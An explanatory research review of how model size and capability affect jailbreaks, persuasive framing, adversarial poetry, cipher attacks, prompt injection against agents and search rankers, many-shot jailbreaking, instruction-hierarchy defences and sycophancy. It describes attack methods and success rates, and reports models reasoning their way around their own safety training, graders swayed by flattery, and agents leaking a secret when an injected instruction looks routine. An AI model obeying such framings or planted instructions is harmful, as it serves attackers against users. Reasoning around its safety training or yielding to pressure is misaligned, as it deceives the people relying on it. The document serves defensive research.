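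The benefit of longer reasoning can reverse if an attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained anything harmful or secret, regardless of the final answer. In tests with planted instructions, one 14-billion-parameter model passed this check about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Some decline is expected because one bad token anywhere counts as a failure. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, the chance of at least one would rise from 1% in 100 tokens to 80% in 16,000. A password leaked in the reasoning is a real failure, but a planted instruction that appears there may do no harm if the model goes on to reject it, unless the model can use tools while it is still reasoning.

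Attackers can also target the reasoning process. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models reason less, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. Developers can at least monitor for this attack, since unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

Reasoning helped less against images altered to mislead a model. In OpenAI's tests, such images still fooled a version of o1 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose that a model can apply a safety rule only if it can still make sense of the attacked input, which adversarial training helps it do. In their tests on models that read both images and text, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until they adversarially trained the part that processes images, after which it gained significantly. This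 evidence comes from images and may not carry over to text, but it suggests that reasoning adds to adversarial training and can't replace it.

Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after training on harmless maths or code problems, models sometimes used their reasoning to get around their own safety training and helped with harmful requests. They still recognised that the requests were harmful, but had become more compliant and judged the harm to be less serious. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its refusal rate on safety benchmarks above 95%, without making it worse at reasoning.

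## Persuasion and framing in ordinary language

Most GCG strings are improbable enough as text for a perplexity filter to catch. Persuasive requests read like ordinary messages, so Zeng and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their tests of defences against persuasion. A model or filter has to recognise the purpose of such a request to stop it, and the wording can make that purpose harder to recognise.

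### Same aim, different wording

Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training examples. Those harmful requests tend to use alarming words, state a bad purpose openly or make a blunt demand. An attacker can remove these features, or surround them with innocent ones, and still ask for the same content. The model may then respond as it would to the harmless messages that the reworded request resembles.

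Take the homework tutor that refuses to write whole essays. A pupil who wants one could add a reason or a setting.

| Type of framing | What the pupil adds |
|---|---|
| Authority | The head teacher has approved the use of complete model answers |
| Evidence | Research shows that pupils learn best from finished examples |
| Emotion | The pupil has been ill and is afraid of failing the course |
| Fiction | In the pupil's short story, a character reads her essay aloud |

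In each case the pupil gets an essay if the tutor agrees. But some of these reasons may be true, and a model that ignored all reasons would be of little use. A reason should matter when the risk depends on who is asking, as when a nurse asks about drug doses, but not when the answer would be equally dangerous in anyone's hands. If the rewording changes the pupil's aim, for example to learning how to plan an essay, the tutor can properly help.

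Zeng and colleagues took 40 techniques from research on human persuasion and sorted them into 13 strategies. Their example of a logical appeal, meant to get someone to stop smoking, lists the diseases that smoking causes and the benefits of quitting. They then sent 33,600 persuasive versions of 42 harmful requests to GPT-3.5, which blocked all 42 in their plain form. Logical appeals and endorsements from authorities were among the most effective techniques, while threats generally did poorly.

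That ranking doesn't hold for every model. In *PsychJail* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was susceptible to logic and storytelling, while Gemma 2 9B was susceptible almost only to storytelling. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026) found that early offers of a reward were associated with failed attempts on GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B but with successful ones on GLM-4.7. The choice of technique made little difference in *SycoEval-EM* (2026), where simulated patients pressed 19 models for treatment and all five tactics worked between 35% and 39% of the time.

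Persuasive prompts usually differ from plain ones in length and context as well as in their appeal, so Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. In one pair, the question comes from either a famous scientist or a stranger standing next to her. Across 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, persuasion raised compliance with requests about making regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%. The largest rise, from 47% to 83%, came when the user had first made an easier request of the same kind. The researchers chose substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so these rates describe borderline requests, not harmful requests in general.

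### Where the claim about stronger models began

The claim that stronger models are easier to persuade comes from a second experiment by Zeng and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write persuasive versions of requests, using 230 examples that had already worked, and then used it to rewrite 50 harmful requests. Each trial went through the 40 techniques until one succeeded, so three trials allowed up to 120 prompts per request. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within three trials, or three rounds of rewriting for PAIR.

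| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Persuasion succeeded on 44 requests to GPT-4 and 43 to GPT-3.5. If we treat the results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from GPT-4 being 11 points harder to persuade to 15 points easier. After ten trials the order reversed, with success on 94% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 92% of those to GPT-4. PAIR shows a wider gap, 27 requests against 21, but that could also be due to chance.

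Two features of the test could also have shifted the comparison in opposite directions. The 230 training examples had all worked on GPT-3.5, which should have made the attack better suited to that model. Only replies with the judge's top score for harm counted as failures, so GPT-4 may have failed more often because it wrote fuller answers.

GCG's fall from 86% to 0% is far too large to be chance, but the two attacks were not tested under the same conditions. The persuasion attack ran directly against GPT-4 and could keep trying new techniques, while the GCG strings were developed on open models such as Llama 2 and had to transfer to GPT-4. Persuasion still worked on a newer model where one set of transferred strings had stopped working, but this doesn't show that persuasion had become more effective.

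The results for Claude are harder to fit with a general rule, because persuasion never worked on Claude 2 even though it was much more capable than Llama 2 7B. Zeng and colleagues therefore limited their claim to model families susceptible to persuasion, and suggested that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training might explain the difference.

### Framed requests at different sizes

Later tests within model families give conflicting results on the effect of size. *HarmBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and models, found no correlation between size and robustness in six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It counted an attack as successful if the model clearly attempted the harmful task, even if the content was wrong. For requests for copyrighted text, however, the model had to produce the actual text. Attacks of this kind succeeded more often on the largest models,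 probably because the small ones couldn't reproduce the text.

In *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025), a readable attack that draws on a model's reasoning succeeded about 8 to 12 percentage points more often on larger versions of the same models than on smaller ones. The attacks in *JailBound* (2026) worked best on mid-sized versions and less well on smaller and larger ones. The most vulnerable sizes were 14 billion parameters for Qwen 2.5, 9 billion for Qwen 3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma.

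A success rate for framed requests mixes two things, how readily the model answers the plain request and how much the framing adds. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, separated them by sending 12 models the same kinds of harmful request, 400 in plain form and 400 inside published jailbreak templates. The effect of the framing can then be written as

odds multiplier = odds of success with framing ÷ odds of success without it,

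where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a success rate p. The results for Qwen 2.5 were as follows.

| Size | Plain | Framed | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18 |
| 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 11 |
| 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 8 |

Llama models showed a similar fall in success with size. Across all 12 models, the multiplier ranged from about 6 to 18. It was slightly lower on average for large models, although Pal calculates that a small rate of judging errors could account for the difference. Framing therefore helped the attacker at every size, but it didn't help more against larger models, contrary to the common account.

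Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a local machine and reached the large ones through online services, so size isn't the only difference between them. The templates also mixed persuasion with role-play and other formats, so the failure rates don't measure persuasion alone. Training clearly mattered too. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, failed on 25.4% of framed requests, less than half the rate of the slightly smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

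### Requests in verse

Poetry is a useful test because it changes the form of a request without giving the model a reason to comply. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 20 human-written poems on 25 models. A harmless example in the paper describes a baker's oven in verse and ends by asking how to make a layered cake. They also used DeepSeek R1 to turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. On average, models gave unsafe replies to 8.1% of these requests in prose and 43.1% in verse.

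Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models resisted better than larger ones from the same company, but their figures only partly support this. The table lists each family's models from smaller or cheaper to larger.

| Models | 20 poems | 1,200 converted requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 0%, 5%, 10% | 1.5%, 3.7%, 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 10%, 45%, 35% | 0.6%, 9.7%, 5.5% |
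| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 75%, 90%, 100% | 64.8%, 65.8%, 66.7% |
| Mistral Small, Mistral Large | 80%, 85% | 65.5%, 69.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 Max | 70%, 90% | 69.1%, 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | 70%, 70% | 49.6%, 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B | 65%, 50% | 23.3%, 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4 | 45%, 35% | 35.6%, 34.4% |

Each handwritten poem counts for five percentage points, so the trend for GPT-5 in the first column is a difference of two poems. The second column is more reliable and confirms the trend for GPT-5, though at low rates. But GPT-OSS, the pair with the clearest difference in size, shows a large effect in the opposite direction. The paper also cites Grok as an example of the trend, although the larger Grok model did slightly better on both sets.

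The company behind a model mattered much more than its size. Anthropic's models gave unsafe replies to an average of 5.2% of the converted requests, compared with 8.7% for OpenAI's and 72.0% for DeepSeek's. These figures depend on three AI judges that were also among the models tested, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

### When there is no refusal to overcome

Persuasion also works on tasks that safety training doesn't cover. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, models graded incorrect maths solutions from 0 to 5. Some solutions included a sentence added to persuade the grader, such as a compliment or a claim that an expert had checked the work. The added sentence counted as successful if it raised the mark at all. By that measure, persuasion worked more often on Llama 3.1 70B than on the 8-billion-parameter version, and more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini.

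However, other results in the same study suggest that more capable models are harder to sway. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B was very easy to sway. For Qwen 2.5, the appeals raised the average mark given by the 14-billion-parameter model in 40 of 42 combinations of appeal and maths test, but did so in only 30 for the 72-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o's marks rose in 14 of the 42 combinations and fell slightly on average across all 42. Telling GPT-4o that most people agreed with the solution lowered its marks on all six tests. A model that understands an appeal better may therefore give the solution a lower mark because of it.

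Framing can also disguise an instruction inside a document. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an AI agent a dummy secret and asked it to summarise a web page containing an instruction to send the secret elsewhere. Ten obvious kinds of injection succeeded in 19.5% of trials on Llama 3.1 8B, 10.0% on GPT-4o mini and none on GPT-4o. When the researchers reworded the instruction to make sending the secret look like a routine technical step in the task, the success rate rose to 62.5% on both smaller models and 40.0% on GPT-4o.

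Those averages don't show how widely success varied between wordings. Two of the reworded pages worked every time on GPT-4o, but one of them never worked on GPT-4o mini. When Rahman and Kim paraphrased the instruction on the other page in five ways, success on GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would succeed with at least one about 96% of the time. But 13 new framings that the researchers wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials. A test that uses only one wording of each attack can therefore make the same model look safe or highly vulnerable, depending on the wording.

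GPT-4o seems to have followed injected instructions that looked like part of its task and ignored those that looked foreign to it. When Rahman and Kim removed the instruction to keep the secret confidential, the obvious injections still failed, and success with the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The confidentiality instruction had little effect, so the rewording probably didn't work by persuading GPT-4o to disregard it.

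The weakness also depends on the system around the model. The same kind of page failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, though Rahman and Kim couldn't tell why.

### Comprehension, helpfulness and coverage

Zeng and colleagues suggested that stronger models respond more to persuasion both because they understand it better and because they are more helpful. A third possible explanation is that safety training consists mostly of plain requests, and each of the three leads to different predictions.

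If comprehension is the cause, framing should raise the success rate more in models that are better at language, especially when the wording is hard to follow. A model that doesn't understand the request should give a confused or irrelevant reply rather than a refusal. The GPT-5 results on poetry fit this explanation, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors. But they labelled both refusals and harmless, off-topic answers as safe, so we can't tell from their figures which kind of reply the small models gave. Pal's multipliers didn't rise with model size, which counts against the explanation.

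One result from Zeng and colleagues does support it. Breaking the words of a persuasive prompt into unusual tokens cut the attack's success rate from 92% on both models to 24% on Llama 2, but only to 76% on GPT-4. The stronger model could probably still read the damaged prompt.

Testing a model in several languages is another way to vary comprehension, because it may know some languages much better than others. For *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,800 persuasive prompts in English, translated them into four Indian languages and tested five open models of 4 to 24 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 72.3% of prompts in Hindi, 66.5% in Marathi, 66.4% in Bengali, 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable in languages they handle fluently, and that a low success rate may reflect poor language skills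 rather than safety.

The ranking depends heavily on one model. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which its developers trained mainly on Hindi and English, failed on 68.3% of prompts in Hindi but only 26.1% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. Without it, the average failure rate is highest in Bengali (76.3%), and Hindi falls to third among the four Indian languages (73.5%). Across all five models, the average rate in English, probably the language most of them know best, is no higher than in Marathi or Bengali. Nanda also refused outright more than half the time in Bengali and Punjabi, compared with 15% in Hindi. Poor comprehension should mostly produce muddled answers rather than refusals.

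The model's fluency in Punjabi does have an effect, but this may come more from how well it writes the language than from how well it reads it. When Mondal and colleagues gave a model Punjabi prompts about illegal activity and told it to answer in English, the success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. The prompts were still in Punjabi, so the model must have understood many of them already, and it could apparently write a more complete harmful answer in English.

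**The helpfulness explanation** is a version of Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, argue that models learn from human text how people yield to authority or peer pressure, and that training models to be pleasant and cooperative strengthens this habit. Meincke and colleagues give a similar account. If this explanation is right, simple social cues should work even when they add no information and even when there is no refusal to overcome. The cases of the famous scientist and the flattered grader both fit. More training for helpfulness should also make a model of the same size easier to persuade, but none of these studies tested this. The explanation does not easily account for the effect of poetry, because a poem applies no social pressure and gives no reason to help.

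If these failures come from narrow coverage in safety training, any unfamiliar form of request should work, whether or not it contains an argument. Models should also differ more by developer than by size, and training on one form should protect mainly against similar ones. Results for poetry fit the first two predictions well. *HarmBench* supports the third. Its researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against GCG, and this helped less against readable attacks such as PAIR than against GCG. Coverage also explains how Claude 2 could resist every persuasive prompt in 2023 while less capable models complied.

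But coverage can't explain failures that involve no refusal, such as inflated maths marks or GPT-4o treating a planted instruction as part of its task. In the injection tests, an inability to recognise the attack doesn't explain the failures either. As an agent, GPT-4o mini followed the planted instructions on most of the 80 reworded pages, but it flagged all 80 when asked only to look for such instructions.

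Narrow coverage is therefore the best-supported explanation for jailbreaks by framing, while models' tendency to cooperate better explains the failures of graders and agents. A model seems to need to understand a request before it can fulfil it, but there is little evidence that better comprehension keeps making models easier to persuade. Researchers often use newer models to write the prompts, so some apparent trends may reflect stronger attackers.

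All of these studies compare finished models, which differ in several ways at once. A cleaner experiment would train one model family at several sizes and vary the amount of helpfulness training. Some versions would get only plain harmful requests as safety examples, while others would get the same number in many styles. Researchers would then measure the odds multiplier between plain and framed requests. If comprehension is the cause, the multiplier should rise with model size. If cooperation is the cause, it should rise with helpfulness training. If the problem is that safety examples cover too few styles, varied examples should shrink the multiplier at every size.

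## Attacks that depend on the target's own abilities

Some attacks work only if the model can carry out an instruction buried in a document, pick up a pattern from hundreds of examples, or decode a disguised message. A weak model can be safe from such an attack because it can't do what the attack requires, and it may lose that protection as it improves. By contrast, better comprehension may do little to make a persuasive request more effective, because most models can already read one.

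### Understanding an attack and resisting it

An attack of this kind succeeds only if the model understands it well enough to carry it out and then fails to resist it. The success rate is therefore

attack success = u × y,

where u is the probability that the model understands the attack and y is the probability that it gives in once it has understood. The figures below are invented.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
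|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the attack (u) | 10% | 80% | 95% |
| Gives in if it understands (y) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Attack succeeds | 9% | 48% | 19% |

Resistance improved with each increase in size, but the attack worked five times as often on the medium model as on the small one because understanding increased eightfold while the chance of giving in fell by only a third. From the medium model to the large one, understanding had little room left to improve, so better resistance lowered the success rate.

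Success rises with size as long as u grows by a larger factor than y shrinks. Because u can't exceed 100%, success must eventually stop rising unless resistance gets worse, but it doesn't have to fall. If y stayed at 90% at every size, success would climb from 9% to 72% and then to 86%. If an attack is so simple that even small models understand it, u starts near 100% and only changes in y matter. That may be why persuasive requests showed no consistent rise with size.

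Researchers can't tell from a success rate alone why an attack failed. The small model, at 9%, looks safer than the large model, at 19%, but it has almost no resistance and would often comply if the attacker found a simpler wording. Researchers can separate misunderstanding from resistance by recording whether each reply missed the attack, resisted it or complied. Then u = (resisted + complied) ÷ all replies, and y = complied ÷ (resisted + complied). The formula is still a simplification, because a model that understands an attack better may also be better at recognising it as an attack.

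Disguised requests show most clearly that an attack can depend on what the target understands. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) found that one kind of disguise failed on the smallest Gemma 3 models because they didn't understand it, while larger ones tended to be more vulnerable. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that encoded requests got only gibberish from older models but worked on some newer ones that could follow the encoding. Wei and colleagues saw the same change between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

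### Instructions planted in text

Prompt injection relies on a model's ability to follow instructions, which developers work hard to improve. McKenzie and colleagues tested prompt injection directly in one of the 11 inverse scaling tasks they collected through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Each prompt asked the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences, gave several worked examples, and told the model not to follow any instructions in the text that followed. The last sentence then contained a command, such as to list the seven dwarves. The correct response was to copy the sentence, including the command.

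McKenzie and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 of these prompts, meaning −log of the probability that the model gave to the right continuation. The loss dropped as training computation approached about 10²¹ operations, then rose in every model series. They suggest that the smallest models couldn't do the copying task, somewhat larger ones copied whatever they saw, and the largest began to follow the commands. If so, the loss was high at both ends of the range, but only the large models were being hijacked. The models with the highest loss at large scale were among the series tuned to follow instructions, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers didn't put the prompts into the dialogue format intended for Anthropic's tuned models, which may have affected the results.

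A rising loss can also exaggerate the trend. If the probability of the right continuation falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, although the model would be wrong most of the time in both cases. Some of the rise may therefore occur because large models are more confident in the wrong response.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that, on other tasks in the contest, models first learn an easy task that resembles the real one and later learn the real one. If the same happens with planted instructions, an even larger model should understand both the command and the earlier rule against obeying it. None of the model series they tested on this task had reached that point.

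Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, asked six model families to translate 817 questions, each preceded by an instruction to answer the question instead. GPT-3 and the early InstructGPT models translated English into German or French most reliably at 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and did much worse at larger sizes. Two later tuned models, which the researchers treat as the same size as the largest of these, reversed this decline. Instruction tuning alone can't explain the reversal, because the early InstructGPT models were also instruction-tuned. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that the later models understood instructions better, possibly because their base model had been trained on code.

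As the chat versions of Llama 2 grew, the attack succeeded more often and then less often, as in the invented example. The base versions got steadily worse with size when translating into English, but including one correct translation in the prompt removed most of that decline. Whether larger models do worse can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

The test's scoring was crude, because it counted any output that ended in a question mark as a translation. Some base Llama 2 models scored well by repeating the English question, and some T5 models scored badly because they produced only blank spaces. Sun and Miceli-Barone also found that models answered more questions when the text was in English, and suggest that an English instruction distracts models more because they know English best. Under attack, models translated 62.9% of questions from German into English but only 48.6%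 from English into German. Without the attack, the rates were 90.4% and 73.1%, a slightly wider gap. English text therefore made models more likely to answer the question with or without the attack, and there's little sign that it made the attack stronger.

### Search results and agents

Some search systems use language models to rank pages, which gives website owners a reason to plant instructions that raise their pages' rank. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of planted text. One told the model to choose the document containing it, and the other redefined what counts as relevant. To test a whole search system, they took the top 100 results from a simple keyword search, added the text to every irrelevant document, and had a model rerank the results. They scored the order of the top ten from 0 to 1. The table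 shows the score without an attack and the average share of it that the attacks removed.

| Model | Score without attack | Share lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.23 | none |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.67 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 | 76% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.55 | 55% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.62 | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 64% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | 74% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.72 | 66% |

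Larger models were mostly easier to hijack, though the largest in each family was slightly harder to hijack than the next size down. The smallest Gemma model seems to have been too weak for the attack to matter. Its rankings scored much worse than the keyword search's 0.51, and the planted text hardly changed them.

Success also depended on the kind of instruction. When the model had to choose between two documents, a direct command to pick one worked 16% of the time on the smallest Gemma model and 99% on the largest, but at least 90% of the time on every Qwen3 model. Redefining relevance worked on Qwen3 only 3% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters and 8% at 8 billion, then 98% at 14 billion. We'd expect such a jump if the smaller models couldn't apply the new definition. But redefining relevance also worked 75% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which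 the two-step formula doesn't explain. That model's choices may simply have changed whenever the text changed. Adding harmless text to the documents would test this.

Flan-T5, an older Google family, shows that a model can be good at a task and still be hard to hijack. Its two versions scored 0.66 and 0.69 without an attack, and their scores did not drop under attack. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which reads the whole input in both directions before writing anything. Another possible explanation is that Flan-T5 is poor at following unfamiliar instructions. Even without an attack, it failed to produce a ranked list in the required format.

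*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler injections against Qwen 2.5 and found success rates of 32.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 37.5% at 1.5 billion, 37.1% at 3 billion, 47.0% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. The rise up to 7 billion is fairly clear. The fall at 14 billion is less certain, because a gap of 4.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance with 480 test prompts, and the researchers had to compress the largest model to fit it on their hardware. Llama 3.1 8B did the original task just as well as Qwen 2.5 7B, but attacks on it succeeded only 27.1% of the time. That difference of about 20 points between two models of similar size is larger than the whole range across the Qwen sizes.

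These studies give better evidence that injections can start to work as models grow than that they stop working at larger sizes. The largest models can still resist injections. In Hofer and colleagues' agent tests, the readable injections that often worked on Qwen3 4B rarely worked on GPT-5. But GPT-5 differs from Qwen3 in its training as well as its size.

### Learning from bad examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability. The attacker writes a long invented conversation in which an assistant keeps answering requests that it should refuse, then adds the real request at the end. The attack became practical when developers raised the limit on prompt length. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that limit was about the length of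 a long essay at the start of 2023, and just over a year later some models could accept prompts as long as several long novels.

On several kinds of harmful request, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that its strength follows a power law:

average of −log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K.

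n is the number of examples, C reflects how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start, and α is how fast the model learns from the examples. K is a floor that can stop the attack from ever fully succeeding; it is zero in the simplest case.

Suppose an attacker wants to lower the left side to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%. With invented values of C = 4 and α = 0.5, this takes (4 ÷ 0.5)², or 64, examples. If safety training doubles C, the attacker needs 256, which is an obstacle when prompts must be short but not when they can be very long. If a larger model learns faster, with α = 0.6 and the original C, the attacker needs only 32.

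Anil and colleagues tested five sizes of Claude 2.0 model, all tuned with reinforcement learning, and found that larger ones tended to have a higher α and to need fewer examples. Standard tuning made the harmful reply less likely at the start but did not lower α. Further training against this attack raised the number of examples needed, but the attack could still succeed in very long prompts.

This is the strongest evidence for the common account, because the models share a family and a general method of training, and the attack uses readable text. But the attack works through learning from examples, and the same kind of power law appeared on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions. Mo and colleagues also found that larger base models copied bad examples more often. So the attack is probably stronger on larger models because they learn better from examples, and readable attacks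 that don't use that ability may not follow the same trend.

Later work only partly supports this finding. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025) tested 8-billion-parameter models, including that one, and found that adding examples did not consistently make jailbreaks more successful. It suggests that models of this size may be worse at retaining information from long prompts, or that their developers trained them against prompts with particular numbers of examples. The studies also used different measures. The power law describes the probability of a harmful reply, while *PANDAS* measured whether jailbreaks succeeded, and the probability can rise steadily without becoming high enough for the model to write the reply.

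Anthropic had more success with a defence that checks and changes prompts before they reach the model. In one case this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The defence leaves the model's ability to learn from examples intact, but Anthropic was still studying how much it affected ordinary use.

### When larger models withstand bad examples

In a different kind of test, larger models tolerated more mislabelled examples. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, gave 21 models a few texts labelled safe or unsafe, with some labels swapped, and then asked them to label new text. They measured the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still got more than 70% of its answers right. With eight examples, this share was 0.44 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 0.51 for the 1.5B model and 0.59 for the 3B model. The trend did not continue to the 7B model, which with four examples tolerated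 a slightly smaller share than the 3B model, 0.57 against 0.60.

These results are consistent with those of Anil and colleagues. In many-shot jailbreaking, hundreds of examples all show the bad behaviour, so a model that learns faster picks it up sooner. With mislabelled examples, the evidence conflicts, and a more capable model can use what it already knows to decide which labels to trust.

Prior knowledge must explain part of the result. If 59% of the labels are wrong, a model that relied on them would learn the opposite rule, so a model that stays above 70% accuracy is largely not using the examples. Yet Zhang and colleagues chose this task because they thought it required learning from the examples. They also write that they swapped at most half the labels, which makes any reported tolerance above 0.5 hard to interpret.

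Tuning made almost no difference in models that could do the task. The base and tuned 3-billion-parameter versions both scored 0.60. The other models' near-zero scores reflect their inability to learn the task, since most of them couldn't reach 70% accuracy even with correct labels.

The paper's proof applies to a much simpler system, a single-layer model that solves linear regression problems. The disturbance this model can tolerate grows with the square root of the width of its attention heads, the parts that relate one piece of text to another, so doubling the width should raise tolerance by about 41%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has heads twice as wide as those of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but its tolerance was only 16% higher. The proof gives a reason why size might help, but the evidence for the trend in real models comes from the tests.

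### Ranking instructions by source

An assistant that couldn't follow instructions would be hard to hijack but useless, so developers use training to try to change which instructions a model obeys. The usual ranking puts the developer's instructions first and the user's second, and gives no authority to text from emails, web pages or tools.

1. **Marking.** Software puts special tokens around each piece of text to show where it came from. It removes those tokens from outside text so that an attacker can't forge them.
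2. **Conflict.** The developer takes an ordinary task, such as summarising a report, and inserts an unrelated instruction into the report.
3. **Correction.** Training makes the model more likely to write the summary and ignore the planted instruction. Preference training also makes a reply that obeys the instruction less likely.

Yu and colleagues cite StruQ, which relies on structured inputs, and SecAlign, which uses preference training, as defences that separate trusted from untrusted text. In the formula, such training should lower y without changing u. The model would still understand a planted instruction, and could tell the user about it, but wouldn't act on it.

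Yu and colleagues' main experiments suggest that models already have some of the information they need. The researchers gave models the same command either as a request or as part of a note to summarise, and trained a simple classifier to identify which was which from the model's internal activity. The classifier scored 0.92 for both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. Both models still obeyed many planted instructions. Similarly, in Rahman and Kim's tests, GPT-4o mini obeyed instructions that it could recognise as attacks.

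The problem may therefore lie in how models use information about the source when they decide what to do. Yu and colleagues tested this in Qwen by comparing its internal activity in earlier runs where the attack succeeded and where it failed. They then used the difference to change the model's activity just before an agent acted. Across 96 runs, the attack's success rate dropped from 84% to 31%. The same change at a random point in the text left it at 83%. Changing a model's internal activity can therefore restore resistance without retraining, but the difference between successful and failed runs may include more than the source of the instruction.

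A change to the model's internal activity based on runs in a workplace chat worked there but had little effect when the planted text came from the agent's stored memory. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed change did not reduce the success rate of attacks designed to get around it (26.3% without the change and 27.4% with it). Training may generalise better than changing internal activity, but if it doesn't, developers will need training examples from every channel through which outside text can arrive.

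This kind of training doesn't fully prevent attackers from exploiting a model's ability to follow instructions. The *Claudini* attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 70B, which shows that the model could still obey planted instructions when the attack was strong enough. Those attacks relied on optimised strings, so their success doesn't show how often an ordinary planted instruction would work.

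Ranking instructions by source also leaves some cases unsettled. If a user asks an assistant to work through a to-do list in an email, the assistant has to follow some instructions from the email without trusting everything in it. Some planted text contains no command, such as a passage that redefines what counts as relevant. It can look like useful information, so a rule against following instructions in documents may not cover it.

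The ranking helps less with jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and has a right to give instructions. Special tokens could help a model tell a real conversation from one the attacker invented, but only if training makes the model rely on them more than on the pattern of the text. Many-shot jailbreaking still worked when Anil and colleagues changed the labels that showed who was speaking. As the examples accumulated, the model's internal representation of the substitute labels came to resemble that of the real ones, so the model was apparently inferring who was speaking from the pattern of the text.

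## Social pressure against correct answers

A user who says that the capital of Australia is surely Sydney is making a claim, not giving an instruction, so ranking instructions by source doesn't determine how the model should respond. The model has to weigh the claim against what it has learned. Two models can give up correct answers equally often for different reasons. One may have learned the answer only weakly, while the other learned it well but gives great weight to whatever users say. De Marez and colleagues measured these two causes separately.

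### Margin, shift and flip

The researchers give a model a question with one true and one false answer, and read the probability it assigns to each. The truth margin is

S₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

A margin of 0 means that the model finds both answers equally likely, and a margin of 2 means that it finds the true one about seven times as likely. They then ask again with social pressure added, such as a user's claim that the false answer is right, and compute the new margin Sₜ. The shift is

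ΔS = Sₜ − S₀,

which is negative when the pressure moves the model towards the false answer. A flip occurs when S₀ is above zero and Sₜ is below it. In other words, the pressure has to move the model further than the lead that the true answer started with.

The figures below are invented.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without pressure (S₀) | 2 | 8 |
| Shift under pressure (ΔS) | −3 | −5 |
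| Margin under pressure (Sₜ) | −1 | 3 |
| Probability of the true answer under pressure | 27% | 95% |
| Result | flips | keeps the right answer |

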